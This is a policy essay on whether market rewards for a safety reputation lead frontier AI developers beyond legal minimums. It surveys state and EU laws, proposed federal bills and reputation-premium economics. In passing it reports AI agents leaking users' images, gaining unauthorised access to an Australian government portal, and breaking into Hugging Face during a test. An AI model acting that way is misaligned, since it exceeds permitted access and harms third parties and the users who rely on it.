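# Can market rewards for a safety reputation push AI developers above the legal minimum?

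## The claim that law sets a minimum and competition rewards more

Governments regulate the safety of most products by setting a minimum that every seller must meet. Some sellers do more, because customers pay extra for a safer product or because an accident would damage their reputation. Some company heads and policy writers want a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI), in which the law would set a minimum and competition would reward developers that exceed it.

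The argument is mainly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Safety therefore means preventing many kinds of harm, from giving wrong answers and leaking data to helping someone build a biological weapon.

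The floor is the minimum safety practice or performance that the law requires and can enforce, so it excludes duties that no authority can check or punish. Above-floor safety is costly safety work that no law in force requires, such as delaying a release for another month of testing. The firm earns any reward for this work through its safety reputation, which is what buyers, investors and staff believe about how safe its products and conduct are. Those beliefs may be wrong, so a firm may earn nothing extra for care it cannot prove, or earn a great deal from good publicity despite being careless.

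### Six conditions

For competition to lift AI developers above the floor and keep them there, six things have to be true:

1. A floor exists and binds every developer, so that nobody can undercut a careful rival by dropping basic precautions.
2. People outside the firm can observe the safety work that goes beyond the floor.
3. Buyers care about what they observe, enough to change what they buy or what they pay.
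4. The reward exceeds the cost of the extra work.
5. Rivals respond by matching it, and do not simply sell a faster or cheaper product to the customers who care less.
6. The gain lasts under pressure, for instance when a competitor pulls ahead.

Much of the reasoning behind this claim comes from the ordinary economics of product safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, summarises it. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers also know and prefer safety, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with those buyers for years will therefore invest in safety in its own interest. The following sections test these conditions in turn.

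The three researchers doubted that buyers of AI would know enough about a product's safety to reward it. Most customers cannot inspect a complex machine-learning model, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Waiting to count accidents is a poor way to judge safety when the harm from a single accident may be irreversible.

Developers publish documents that could help, but these come from the seller. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a system card is a report, released with a model, on its capabilities, tests and risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this undisclosed. No standardised external audit checks whether a developer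 follows its own framework. Developers don't have a full view either, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

Exceeding the legal minimum on safety costs money for testing and research. It can also delay a product's release, which matters if the first company to market keeps the customers. A firm that sells its safer product at cost has little to lose if buyers catch it cheating, because its reputation earns it no profit. For honesty to be more profitable than cheating, the price must exceed the cost of the safer product by enough to make the reputation worth keeping. This extra amount is called a reputation premium.

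Conditions 4 and 5 are in tension. A developer that improves safety can charge extra for it only until rivals match the improvement, but the rest of the industry is no safer until they do. The argument works only if rivals copy the improvement slowly enough for the leader to profit and quickly enough to protect the public, and there is no obvious reason to expect the market to produce that speed.

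All six conditions are also less likely to hold together than any one is to hold alone, so the argument can be unreliable even if every step is plausible. As an illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding and the chances were independent, all six would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real conditions are not independent, since buyers can hardly respond to what they cannot see, so the combined chance could be higher than 26% even if each condition still had an 80% chance.

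Only a legislator deciding how much to leave to the market needs all six parts of the claim. A hospital that wants to buy a safer model needs to be able to recognise one, but it can benefit even if no rival copies the seller. A developer's board has to worry most about whether the reward covers the cost and for how long.

### Who makes the claim

Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin, two former officials of the American telecoms regulator, gave the fullest statement of the case for combining a legal minimum with market rewards in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). They argued that voluntary codes are weak because nobody enforces them and they protect only as well as their least careful member. They proposed instead a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding the baseline, and continuing oversight with penalties.

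In this version, someone has to create the reward. Wheeler and Levin took the idea from a cybersecurity proposal by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, under which government and the private sector would create incentives for higher tiers of practice. They do not specify what those incentives would be for AI.

Anthropic emphasizes imitation more. Its statement of purpose and values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, commits the company to starting a race to the top, in which one developer's visible safety work would pressure rivals to match it. In the same passage, Anthropic claims that "the market agrees" but offers no evidence.

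Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Amazon cloud-computing event in Washington that the company could make its models secure, reliable and less likely to hallucinate (confidently invent answers), CIO Dive reported. He said he saw no conflict between this and having the best model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'.

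Amodei does not appear to think the race to the top is enough. In September 2026 he published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, he wanted outside evaluators with permanent access to the developers, coordination among frontier developers on common safety standards, and coordination between governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the call.

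Of those who claim that competition rewards safety beyond the legal minimum, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asks the least of governments and rivals. He wrote that developers already have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", because nobody will want an agent that ignores its user's wishes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). "Aligned" here means that the system does what its user intends. He expected trust and alignment to become the capabilities that distinguish models. As proof that a firm will act alone, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model without asking anyone else to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the delay lasted several months and that Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators and named liability for harm as a further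 incentive.

Even this version relies on liability, which is law, and not on customers alone. It is also a case against a coordinated slowdown, not against all legal minimums. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, came closer to opposing any minimum. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, at a conference on the same day as Zuckerberg's post, Huang argued that companies should pause a product they find unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and that new laws were unnecessary.

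### Whose safety the buyer pays for

Zuckerberg's argument is about users, and it is strongest where the user is the one who gets hurt. Failures of buyer-facing safety hurt the customer, while failures of third-party safety hurt people outside the sale. OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 include an example of each. According to Fladgate, its agents leaked users' images onto outside websites, which gives customers good reason to avoid the product. The Australian prime minister made the other case public: an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. That intrusion affected the Australian government whether or not it had ever bought anything from OpenAI.

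Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and they typically expect firms to spend too little on preventing it. Askell and colleagues expected this of AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this underspending as a market failure and gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The people depicted are harmed even though they took no part in the sale.

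The intimate image example is worse for the market argument than the Medicare one. Customers have no use for an agent that strays into a government website, but a customer who wants an intimate image does want the product to make it, so a safeguard makes the product less valuable to that customer. The same is true of someone seeking help with a weapon. A product that is "aligned with the user" doesn't protect other people from a dangerous user.

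Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft faced this problem with facial recognition. A company may prefer to build a system that nobody can use for surveillance or political repression, but if the company faces no liability and no rule against misuse, the safeguards may cost more than they bring in. Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in these safeguards.

Safety for customers and safety for other people overlap. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, and a driver who insists on good brakes protects pedestrians too. Similarly, an AI agent that stays within its task serves its customer and avoids harming strangers, and the same engineering may achieve both. A very large accident would also harm the developer's own customers, which gives the developer some reason to prevent it, though perhaps too little. Askell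 and colleagues add that a company cannot lose more than it owns. It may therefore give too little weight to a disaster whose damage exceeds its ability to pay, and this weakens the liability on which Zuckerberg partly relies. Harm is also hard to trace, because the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the person using it may all share responsibility.

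### The doubts about competition itself

Part of the sceptics' case would hold even if every harm fell on the buyer. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that building a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and a product with many users attracts more. It said that firms in highly competitive markets with these features tend to invest too little in safety. It also said that a risky release could damage trust and reputation, which may give firms a stronger long-term reason for care than short-term competition suggests. Direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking, so both claims rested on theory and on evidence from other industries.

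Competition could cause a race to the bottom, in which developers cut safety because each is afraid of falling behind the others. If one developer saves time by testing less, the others may test less to keep up. They may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

An industry may have a collective reputation, so that one firm's failure also damages trust in its rivals. A developer that advertises its own safety may also remind customers that the technology is risky, and Fortune suggested that Amodei's constant talk of AI's dangers might be part of the problem. At the conference where Huang spoke, Amodei said that after an accident, companies should examine their own record before they attack a competitor's. That is decent advice, but firms that follow it give up one of the plainer ways of competing on safety.

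Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, makes a simpler objection. In an April 2025 post on his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he argues that pressure to be safer does not make every developer safe enough, and that minimum safety practices have to "lift up the floor" (Adler, 2025). He and Anthropic can both be right about the race to the top, because it might improve the typical developer a good deal and leave one or two almost unchanged.

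A buyer can choose a careful developer and ignore the rest, so one careful developer may be enough to protect buyers. But the owner of a network that an agent breaks into didn't choose the agent's developer, and is exposed to the least careful developer whose models are capable of the attack. Most of the risk to third parties therefore comes from developers who fail to match the safety leader.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make companies in established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. If so, it is hard to judge how much the market contributes without first knowing how high the legal minimum already is.

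## What the law already requires of AI developers

Until the end of 2025, AI developers in the United States that published a safety framework were doing more than the law required. In January 2026, California began requiring the largest developers to publish one. Whether a practice exceeds the legal minimum therefore depends on the date. It also depends on whether the law covers the developer and the model, whether it requires the practice itself or only a description of it, and whether an authority can punish violations.

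California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are the two laws aimed at frontier developers that are in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the main duties under the Illinois law start a year later. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

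### The four laws

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the most from "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. A system card can serve as that report.

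"Catastrophic" here covers only single incidents in which a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control.

New York's legislators passed a bill quite different from California's in June 2025. The governor then negotiated changes that replaced much of its text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the attorney general can enforce parts of it. Penalties in the amending bill rise for repeat violations, according to a summary by the legislation tracker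 BillTrack50.

Illinois borrowed most of its law from the other two states but added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as the first of its kind in any state. The audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

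The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and its computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how. Meta declined to sign the code when it opened for signature in 2025, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

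| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Framework and model reports on the Californian pattern; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement to the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
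| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties on large ones | Framework and model reports; yearly independent audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

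For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $600 million, or 3%. Several violations would raise the Californian total, but a board that considered only the fine would still have little reason to worry.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. That is probably right for the companies the laws cover. But the market argument depends on a legal minimum for every developer, and a new company with a very powerful model and little revenue is exempt from California's framework duty. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

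The narrow definition of catastrophe leaves a second gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. California's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A break-in that injures nobody and does modest damage would probably not count. Other law, such as negligence, still applies, but the frontier safety laws mostly cover more serious harm, even though moderate harm like this falls on third parties.

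### Publishing a plan, following it and reaching a level

A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to follow its published plan, or to reach a stated level of safety. Most legal requirements that now apply to American developers concern plans.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds. One company might hold back any model that gives a trained biologist useful help with a weapon, while a competitor holds back only a model that could guide a complete beginner from start to finish. Both comply if they describe their thresholds and stick to them. The law makes the difference visible and leaves others to respond to it. In its findings, the legislature says that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", so California's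 legal minimum already relies in part on someone rewarding the stricter company.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The penalty section, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, allows the attorney general to sue a developer that fails to comply with its framework, so breaking a safety promise in California can now lead to a fine as well as a damaged reputation.

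Penalties for breaking safety promises may make companies promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a pledge to have outsiders test every model, but knows that deadlines will force it to skip the tests for one release in five. If the state caught every breach and imposed penalties of up to $1 million each, the pledge would cost up to $200,000 per release on average. A pledge to use outside testers "where appropriate" would carry little risk of a penalty, because a breach would be hard to prove. The $200,000 is trivial for a large developer, but a lawsuit and bad press would not be, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer wording. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

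But buyers have more reason to believe a promise when breaking it carries a penalty, so an ambitious developer might welcome the duty as a way to prove it means what it says. It would then write precise commitments that a careless rival could not copy without risking a penalty. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much buyers reward precise promises, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

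Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That helps buyers who doubt whether a company keeps its word, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists publication of the audit results among the requirements. But the audit measures whether a developer complies with its plan, not how good the plan is, so a developer with an undemanding plan can pass every year.

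The least common kind of legal minimum is a stated level of safety. The June 2025 version of New York's bill included one. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The prohibition was removed when the bill was rewritten. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's legislature also scaled back SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

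The EU comes closest to requiring a specific level of safety. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as report on them, so Cooley understates the Act by grouping parts of it with the disclosure laws. The Act does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. Signatories to the EU's code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree not to release a model that fails them. However, the European Commission can disagree with a developer's judgement, demand further safeguards and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. The three state laws do not give any authority that power.

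### One practice under each law: outside testing before release

A developer might hire independent experts to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before it goes on sale. A buyer or board member would want to know whether this exceeds the legal minimum.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. The developer's report on each model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. On a plain reading, a developer can lawfully report that they took no part. California has separate laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but SB 53 doesn't make a developer hire one. If a developer's framework promises outside tests, though, skipping them breaks the law. Outside testing can therefore exceed the legal minimum for one company and be compulsory for a rival, which went beyond the minimum when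 it promised the tests.

New York's law requires nothing until January 2027, when its requirements should be much the same as California's because the two laws share so much text. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor will check once a year whether the company followed its plan. This audit does not necessarily involve testing any model, let alone before its release. It could reveal that a developer promised outside tests and did not run them, but it would not require developers to promise them.

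The EU's AI Act requires testing, but not by outsiders. The code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they make a reasonable search and find nobody qualified. So for a signatory with a riskier new model, outside testing is close to the legal minimum. A developer that has not signed may try to persuade the Commission that its own testing is good enough.

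Outside testing before release therefore exceeds the legal minimum in all three states, unless the developer has promised to do it. For a company that has signed the European code, such testing usually does not exceed the minimum, so anyone who says a developer "goes beyond the law" should specify which law they mean.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On paper, an external auditor is more than California law requires.

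The accord is not part of the legal minimum, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's September 2026 report on the signing. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine or order to stop. Developers that keep to the accord therefore exceed the legal minimum wherever the law does not already require the same thing. A signatory could make the accord's promises enforceable by writing them into its published framework, since California could then hold it to them.

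### What Congress might change

None of the federal government's moves against state AI laws is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court but does not repeal them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

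The leading bill on frontier safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Developers could still choose to exceed the federal minimum, but Illinois could no longer raise it, so the public would depend more on whatever safety improvements reputation can bring about.

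Trahan changed course on 19 November, when she published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. No bill text had followed by late November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was also still in committee. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems.

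In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill, and the company confirmed it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would require frameworks, model reports and regular reviews by independent evaluators, and it would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model over an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, but only if the threatened harm was large enough to meet California's definition of a catastrophe.

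The draft's high threshold governs the power to halt a model, and its other duties do not depend on that threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) therefore overstated the problem when it objected that the government could not regulate a model that threatened less harm. The draft's override of state law is harder to defend. In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* pointed out, so the override fits that position only if the draft is strong. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's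 power to write detailed rules. He thought the draft was better on auditors' access to information.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics of the company's draft bill that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that the company would revise the draft to leave states a larger role. He said the danger threshold came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. The blogger thezvi, who published the reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft was not the strong standard Cimino described.

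The draft remains a private proposal. Obernolte co-wrote an AI bill over the summer and still hopes the House will pass it before Democrats take control on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

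## Calculating whether extra safety pays for itself

A developer that exceeds the legal minimum can often cut back on safety without breaking any law, and its customers may take months or years to notice. Until they do, it can charge for the safer model while paying for only the minimum. A safety reputation prevents this only if losing it would cost the developer more than it earns by cheating.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when extra quality pays for itself. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. They also assumed the best case for reputation, in which all of a firm's other customers hear that it cheated one of them before their next purchase and stop buying.

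Firms cheat if the price covers only the cost of the better product, because they have no future profit to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the minimum-quality product is worth, so nobody makes the better one. To get the better product, buyers must pay a premium on every sale, which Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality goods must sell above cost, because sellers could otherwise gain by cutting quality before buyers caught on.

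### The price that keeps a seller honest

Suppose that safety above the legal minimum adds a cost, D, of $3 to each sale, and let P be the reputation premium. A developer that secretly drops to the minimum saves D on each sale for n periods, until buyers find out. After that, it never earns the premium again. The discount rate, r, is the return the developer demands for waiting one period for its money.

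If buyers find out after one period and r is 10%, a dishonest developer gains $3 now and loses P in every later period. At 10%, a payment of P every period forever is worth ten times P today. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable if ten times P is at least $3, so the smallest workable premium is $0.30.

With slower discovery, the cheat saves money for longer and the loss begins later. In today's money, the savings over n periods are worth

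D × ((1 + r)/r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ)

and the premiums lost from then on are worth

P × ((1 + r)/r) × 1/(1 + r)ⁿ.

Honesty pays if the lost premiums are worth at least as much as the savings. Cancelling the common terms leaves

P ≥ D × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the one-period premium as r × D. It then shows how a delay in discovery steepens the relation between price and cost, which gives the same formula.

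| Discount rate per period | Periods before discovery | Premium needed | Premium plus the $3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $0.30 | $3.30 |
| 10% | 3 | $0.99 | $3.99 |
| 50% | 1 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
| 50% | 3 | $7.13 | $10.13 |

Impatience and slow discovery multiply each other's effect on the premium the buyer pays to keep the developer honest. Either one alone leaves the premium at no more than half the cost of the safety itself, but together they push it to more than twice that cost.

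A rival could not win buyers by undercutting these prices if they understood the calculation. In the second row, it could offer the same safety for $3.50 and still make a profit, but buyers would refuse because at that price it would make more by cheating. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to sell the safer product at the price of a minimum-safety product until it has proved itself, and the later premium only repays that loss. Klein and Leffler expected firms to spend the premium on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising a brand name. This spending works like collateral, and because of it a firm earning a premium need not be unusually profitable overall.

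Much of this depends on buyers knowing what safety costs. Klein and Leffler conceded that buyers usually don't, and that a high price may only mean that the firm is inefficient. They thought conspicuous spending could help, since a firm that has spent heavily on its brand must expect to earn the money back from future sales. Such spending is weak evidence for AI, because an expensive advertising campaign shows that a developer has something to lose if customers leave, but not which failures would make them leave.

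Competition can also destroy the premium. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that when firms compete for customers, prices can fall below the level needed to keep quality high. A price war among AI developers could therefore remove the financial incentive for extra safety, even if every customer wanted it. Kranton suggested a possible remedy: industry associations that limit entry, set standards and punish members who break them.

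### What the numbers mean for an AI developer

Customers notice some failures the same day, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. If customers discovered a cut in safety within a month, a developer with a discount rate of 10% a year would need a premium of only about $0.02 on the $3 cost. But if a developer cut back on testing whether its model helps with biological weapons, customers might not find out for years, if ever.

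Shapiro used safety features as an example of what buyers struggle to judge even after purchase. When discovery is a matter of luck, the required premium in the model is the discount rate times the cost of the safety, divided by the chance of discovery in each period. If the safety costs $3 and the discount rate is 10%, a 20% chance of discovery requires a premium of $1.50. A 2% chance requires $15, five times the cost of the safety. A developer whose shortcuts are revealed only by rare accidents is close to the second case.

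Frequent renewals let customers leave sooner, but this doesn't help if a flaw takes three years to surface, because customers have nothing to act on until then. A three-year delay at 10% a year produces the same premium whether the developer bills monthly or annually.

Napel and Oldehaver (2009) note in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* that the discount rate can include, as well as interest, the chance that there will be no next round of competition. Suppose a developer demands a 10% return and believes that, in each period, there is a 27% chance that the market will be decided for good. Its safety reputation would then lose its value, because either a rival would have taken its customers or it would have won and its customers might have nowhere else to go. The developer should therefore act as if its discount rate were about 50%. That belief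 alone moves it from the second row of the table to the last.

A fixed end date undermines honesty more than an uncertain one. Klein and Leffler pointed out that if everyone knows the last period in which a firm will sell, no premium can keep it honest in that period, since it has no future sales to lose. Buyers will then pay only for minimum quality in the last period, so the firm has no future premium to lose in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A premium can still work when the end is uncertain, so in this model a developer that is only worried about being overtaken can have a reason to be honest, while one convinced that the contest will end on a particular date has none.

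Klein and Leffler found that growth, by contrast, lowers the premium a firm needs, because a firm with growing sales has more to lose later. If sales grow by 5% a period and the discount rate is 10%, the premium for a three-period delay falls from $0.99 to about $0.45. If sales grow faster than the discount rate, almost any premium is enough. So a booming AI market is not in itself a reason to expect carelessness. Its effect on safety depends on whether developers think the boom relies on their customers' continued trust.

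The cost per sale depends on the size of the developer. Filtering requests for dangerous content adds a cost to each request, but testing a model before release is mostly a fixed cost. A $30 million testing programme adds $3 to each of 10 million sales, but only $0.30 to each of 100 million, so a larger developer needs a proportionally smaller premium to cover the same work. A company with many other products may need even less, provided that customers who feel cheated by one product also abandon the others. Google, for example, would then have more to lose than a company that sells only AI models.

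The formula is too optimistic for software because it assumes that a cheat sells no more than an honest firm. A firm that has cut its costs would like to sell as much as it can at the higher price, and serving one more user of an AI model costs little. Klein and Leffler calculated that, at an interest rate of 5%, a premium can still work if the cheat's extra sales are less than 20 times the honest firm's total. At 50%, the limit drops to twice the total. They thought reputation unlikely to work where a cheat can expand greatly at little extra cost. Scarce computing capacity and a limited number of customers restrict this expansion, so their warning matters less when chips are short.

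### Who bears the harm

So far the buyer has been willing to pay whatever price keeps the developer honest. Now suppose the $3 of extra safety prevents $10 of expected harm, which is the damage from each possible failure multiplied by its probability, then added together. Society gains $7, but a self-interested buyer will pay no more than its own share of the $10.

A buyer who bears $1 of the $10 of harm will not pay for the safety, which costs $3 even without a premium. A buyer who bears $4 would pay the $3.99 that a patient developer needs when discovery takes three periods, but not the $10.13 that an impatient developer needs. Even a buyer who bore all of the harm would not pay $10.13 to avoid $10 of harm. Klein and Leffler allowed for this outcome when they noted that the premium may exceed what buyers gain from better quality.

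The example also treats safety as a single package, which makes the market look more effective than it is. Suppose the first $1 of work prevents $6 of harm and the remaining $2 prevents $4. A buyer who bears 40% of all harm values the first part at $2.40 and can buy it from the patient developer for $1.33. The buyer values the second part at $1.60, but it costs $2.66 with its premium. If the developer offers the parts separately, the buyer will buy only the first, although the second would prevent twice as much harm as it costs to produce.

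Extra safety is less likely to pay for itself when it protects third parties rather than buyers. Buyers bear little of the harm to third parties, so they will pay little to prevent it. They also learn about these failures more slowly, so the developer needs a larger premium. A company that loses its own data investigates, but a third party whose network an agent has broken into has no subscription to cancel and may not know which model was responsible.

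If nobody can trace the harm to a particular developer, the premium disappears. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2010), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, studied goods such as fruit and vegetables, where shoppers often cannot identify the grower. A grower who pays for safety improves only a collective reputation, and shares the benefit with competitors who paid nothing. They found that minimum quality standards improve welfare in such markets. AI developers are in the same position when investigators cannot link an AI-written fraud or cyberattack to a model.

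To judge whether a safety measure will pay for itself, a board can list the harms it prevents and ask which of them customers would feel and trace back to the company. Protection against data leaks could pass that test. Safeguards against weapons misuse probably would not, however valuable they are, so a board that wants them should not count on customers to pay for them.

### What a floor does to firms already above it

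If a good reputation earns back the cost of some safety measures but not others, a legislator may want to raise the legal minimum. Doing so could lead developers already above it to reduce their safety efforts, or could take away their advantage over careless rivals. Economists have studied this question for other products since the 1970s.

Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to deteriorate when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, and that a minimum standard helps in some of these markets. He also concluded that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger later re-examined the argument in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission and agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so buyers' ignorance alone does not justify one.

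In Shapiro's model, a legal minimum helps honest firms sell safety. The premium depends on how far a cheating firm can cut safety, and a higher minimum limits the cut. If the law made $1 of the $3 compulsory, D would drop to $2, and the premium would fall from $0.99 to $0.66 for the patient developer and from $7.13 to $4.75 for the impatient one. Buyers would get the same safety for less, and some who had refused to pay for it would now do so. Buyers who wanted the cheapest and least safe product would lose, because they could no longer buy it.

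This works only if the law sets a level of safety that a cheating developer cannot go below. A duty to publish a plan does not set such a level by itself, although precise promises that California can enforce under SB 53 would also limit how far a developer's safety could drop. Klein and Leffler expected legal enforcement to be cheaper where an outsider can easily measure what the seller promised. It is easy to establish whether a developer ran a named test before release, but much harder to establish whether it ran the test with care.

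Shapiro found that raising the minimum standard hurts established firms by reducing the value of their good reputations. A careful developer might therefore oppose a stricter law for commercial reasons, even if it already does everything the law would require.

In Shapiro's model, a higher legal minimum makes safety cheaper to sell, but it does not change how much safety a given buyer wants above that minimum. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) found that a higher minimum can also lead the higher-quality firm to raise its quality further.

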